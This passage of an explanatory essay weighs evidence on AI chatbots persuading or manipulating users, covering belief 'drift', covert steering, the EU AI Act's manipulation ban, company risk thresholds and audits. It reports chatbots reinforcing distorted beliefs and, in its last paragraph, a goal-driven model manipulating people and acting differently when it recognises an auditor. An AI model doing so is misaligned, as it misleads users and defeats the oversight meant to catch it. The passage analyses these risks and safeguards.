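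The response rate is better evidence than the election result. That result had many causes, Republicans might have done even worse without the AI-made advertisements, and an advertisement is not a conversation. But a campaign's difficulty in starting conversations is weak evidence about an assistant that people already consult every day. Velez and colleagues provide better evidence on this for political persuasion, and their result supports Simon.

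His case is much weaker for personal matters. Users bring these to the chatbot themselves, so it already has their attention, and they may have nobody else to ask. Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely pushed back when they sought moral verdicts from Claude, and that most of those who had adopted a distorted belief showed no regret. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of behaviour instead of transforming people's politics. That is reassuring about elections, but reinforcement is a danger for someone who already holds a mistaken belief.

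The other reply to Simon is that rare effects matter at scale. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 conversations a day with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Similarly, a 1-point shift could decide a close election. Both calculations are correct, but the 76,000 conversations could harm many people without moving society in any particular direction. Swinging an election would require steering voters toward one side, and the 1-point estimate comes from people researchers paid to use the chatbot, on a topic chosen to be easy.

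Simon worries that governments, parties and news organisations will lose people's trust if they use AI carelessly. If he is right, the danger is partly indirect, because people would lose some of the sources that might otherwise correct a chatbot's mistakes.

### Rules and thresholds

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the main conditions, all of which must hold:

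- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Loneliness is not on that list, though the general ban can still protect lonely people.

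The law could cover some cases of drift because it doesn't require an intention to manipulate. But the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, make an exception for incidental effects if the company took appropriate precautions. They also exempt misleading answers caused by hallucination if the company has warned users that hallucinations can happen. A user who sues her family because of a Swiss law that an AI system made up might therefore have no claim under this ban.

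Some steering would also fall outside the rules. A hidden instruction to argue about basic income looks deceptive, but it would be hard to show that a shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale did anyone significant harm. Scale and cumulative effects count toward harm under the guidelines, though, so the rules might be more likely to apply to a company that tried this on millions of people.

AI companies set their own thresholds, and these differ. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. That April, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, saying it would handle the problem through other policies,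 such as limits on political campaigning.

A capability threshold is a reasonable defence against a model that is exceptionally good at manipulation, but it is poorly suited to drift, which doesn't require exceptional ability. GPT-4o was far from the most capable model of 2026, but it was the main chatbot in many of the delusional spirals that researchers have studied.

| Safeguard | Against steering | Against drift |
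|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Applies if significant harm is likely | Applies in some cases, with exceptions for incidental effects |
| Capability thresholds | Could stop the release of a highly manipulative model | Probably too high to help |
| Outside audits that repeat the same prompts | Can reveal a new slant | Likely to miss it, because the slant depends on the user |
| Tests with long conversations and user histories | Useful if only some users are targets | The most direct check |
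| Slower, shorter replies | Reduce persuasive power | Untested |

Velez and colleagues recommend the audits because covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies. An auditor who asked Grok about baseball in May 2025 could have found the problem quickly. Hackenburg proposes slowing models down, and says in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that companies and regulators could act on this. Slowing the models down removed their advantage over expert debaters, but it would also inconvenience everyone who wants a long answer quickly.

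To counter drift, Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on people's long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and having assistants check in with users occasionally. They haven't tested either idea.

Manipulation would be hardest to detect in a model with its own goals, because reading the operator's instructions would reveal nothing wrong. Audits of the model's replies could still help, unless it recognised the auditor and behaved differently. Training it to seek the truth might not be enough. The forum post on misaligned AIs points out that if a model is already trying to convince people of something false, its earlier training has failed, and there is no clear reason to expect truth-seeking training to have worked better.
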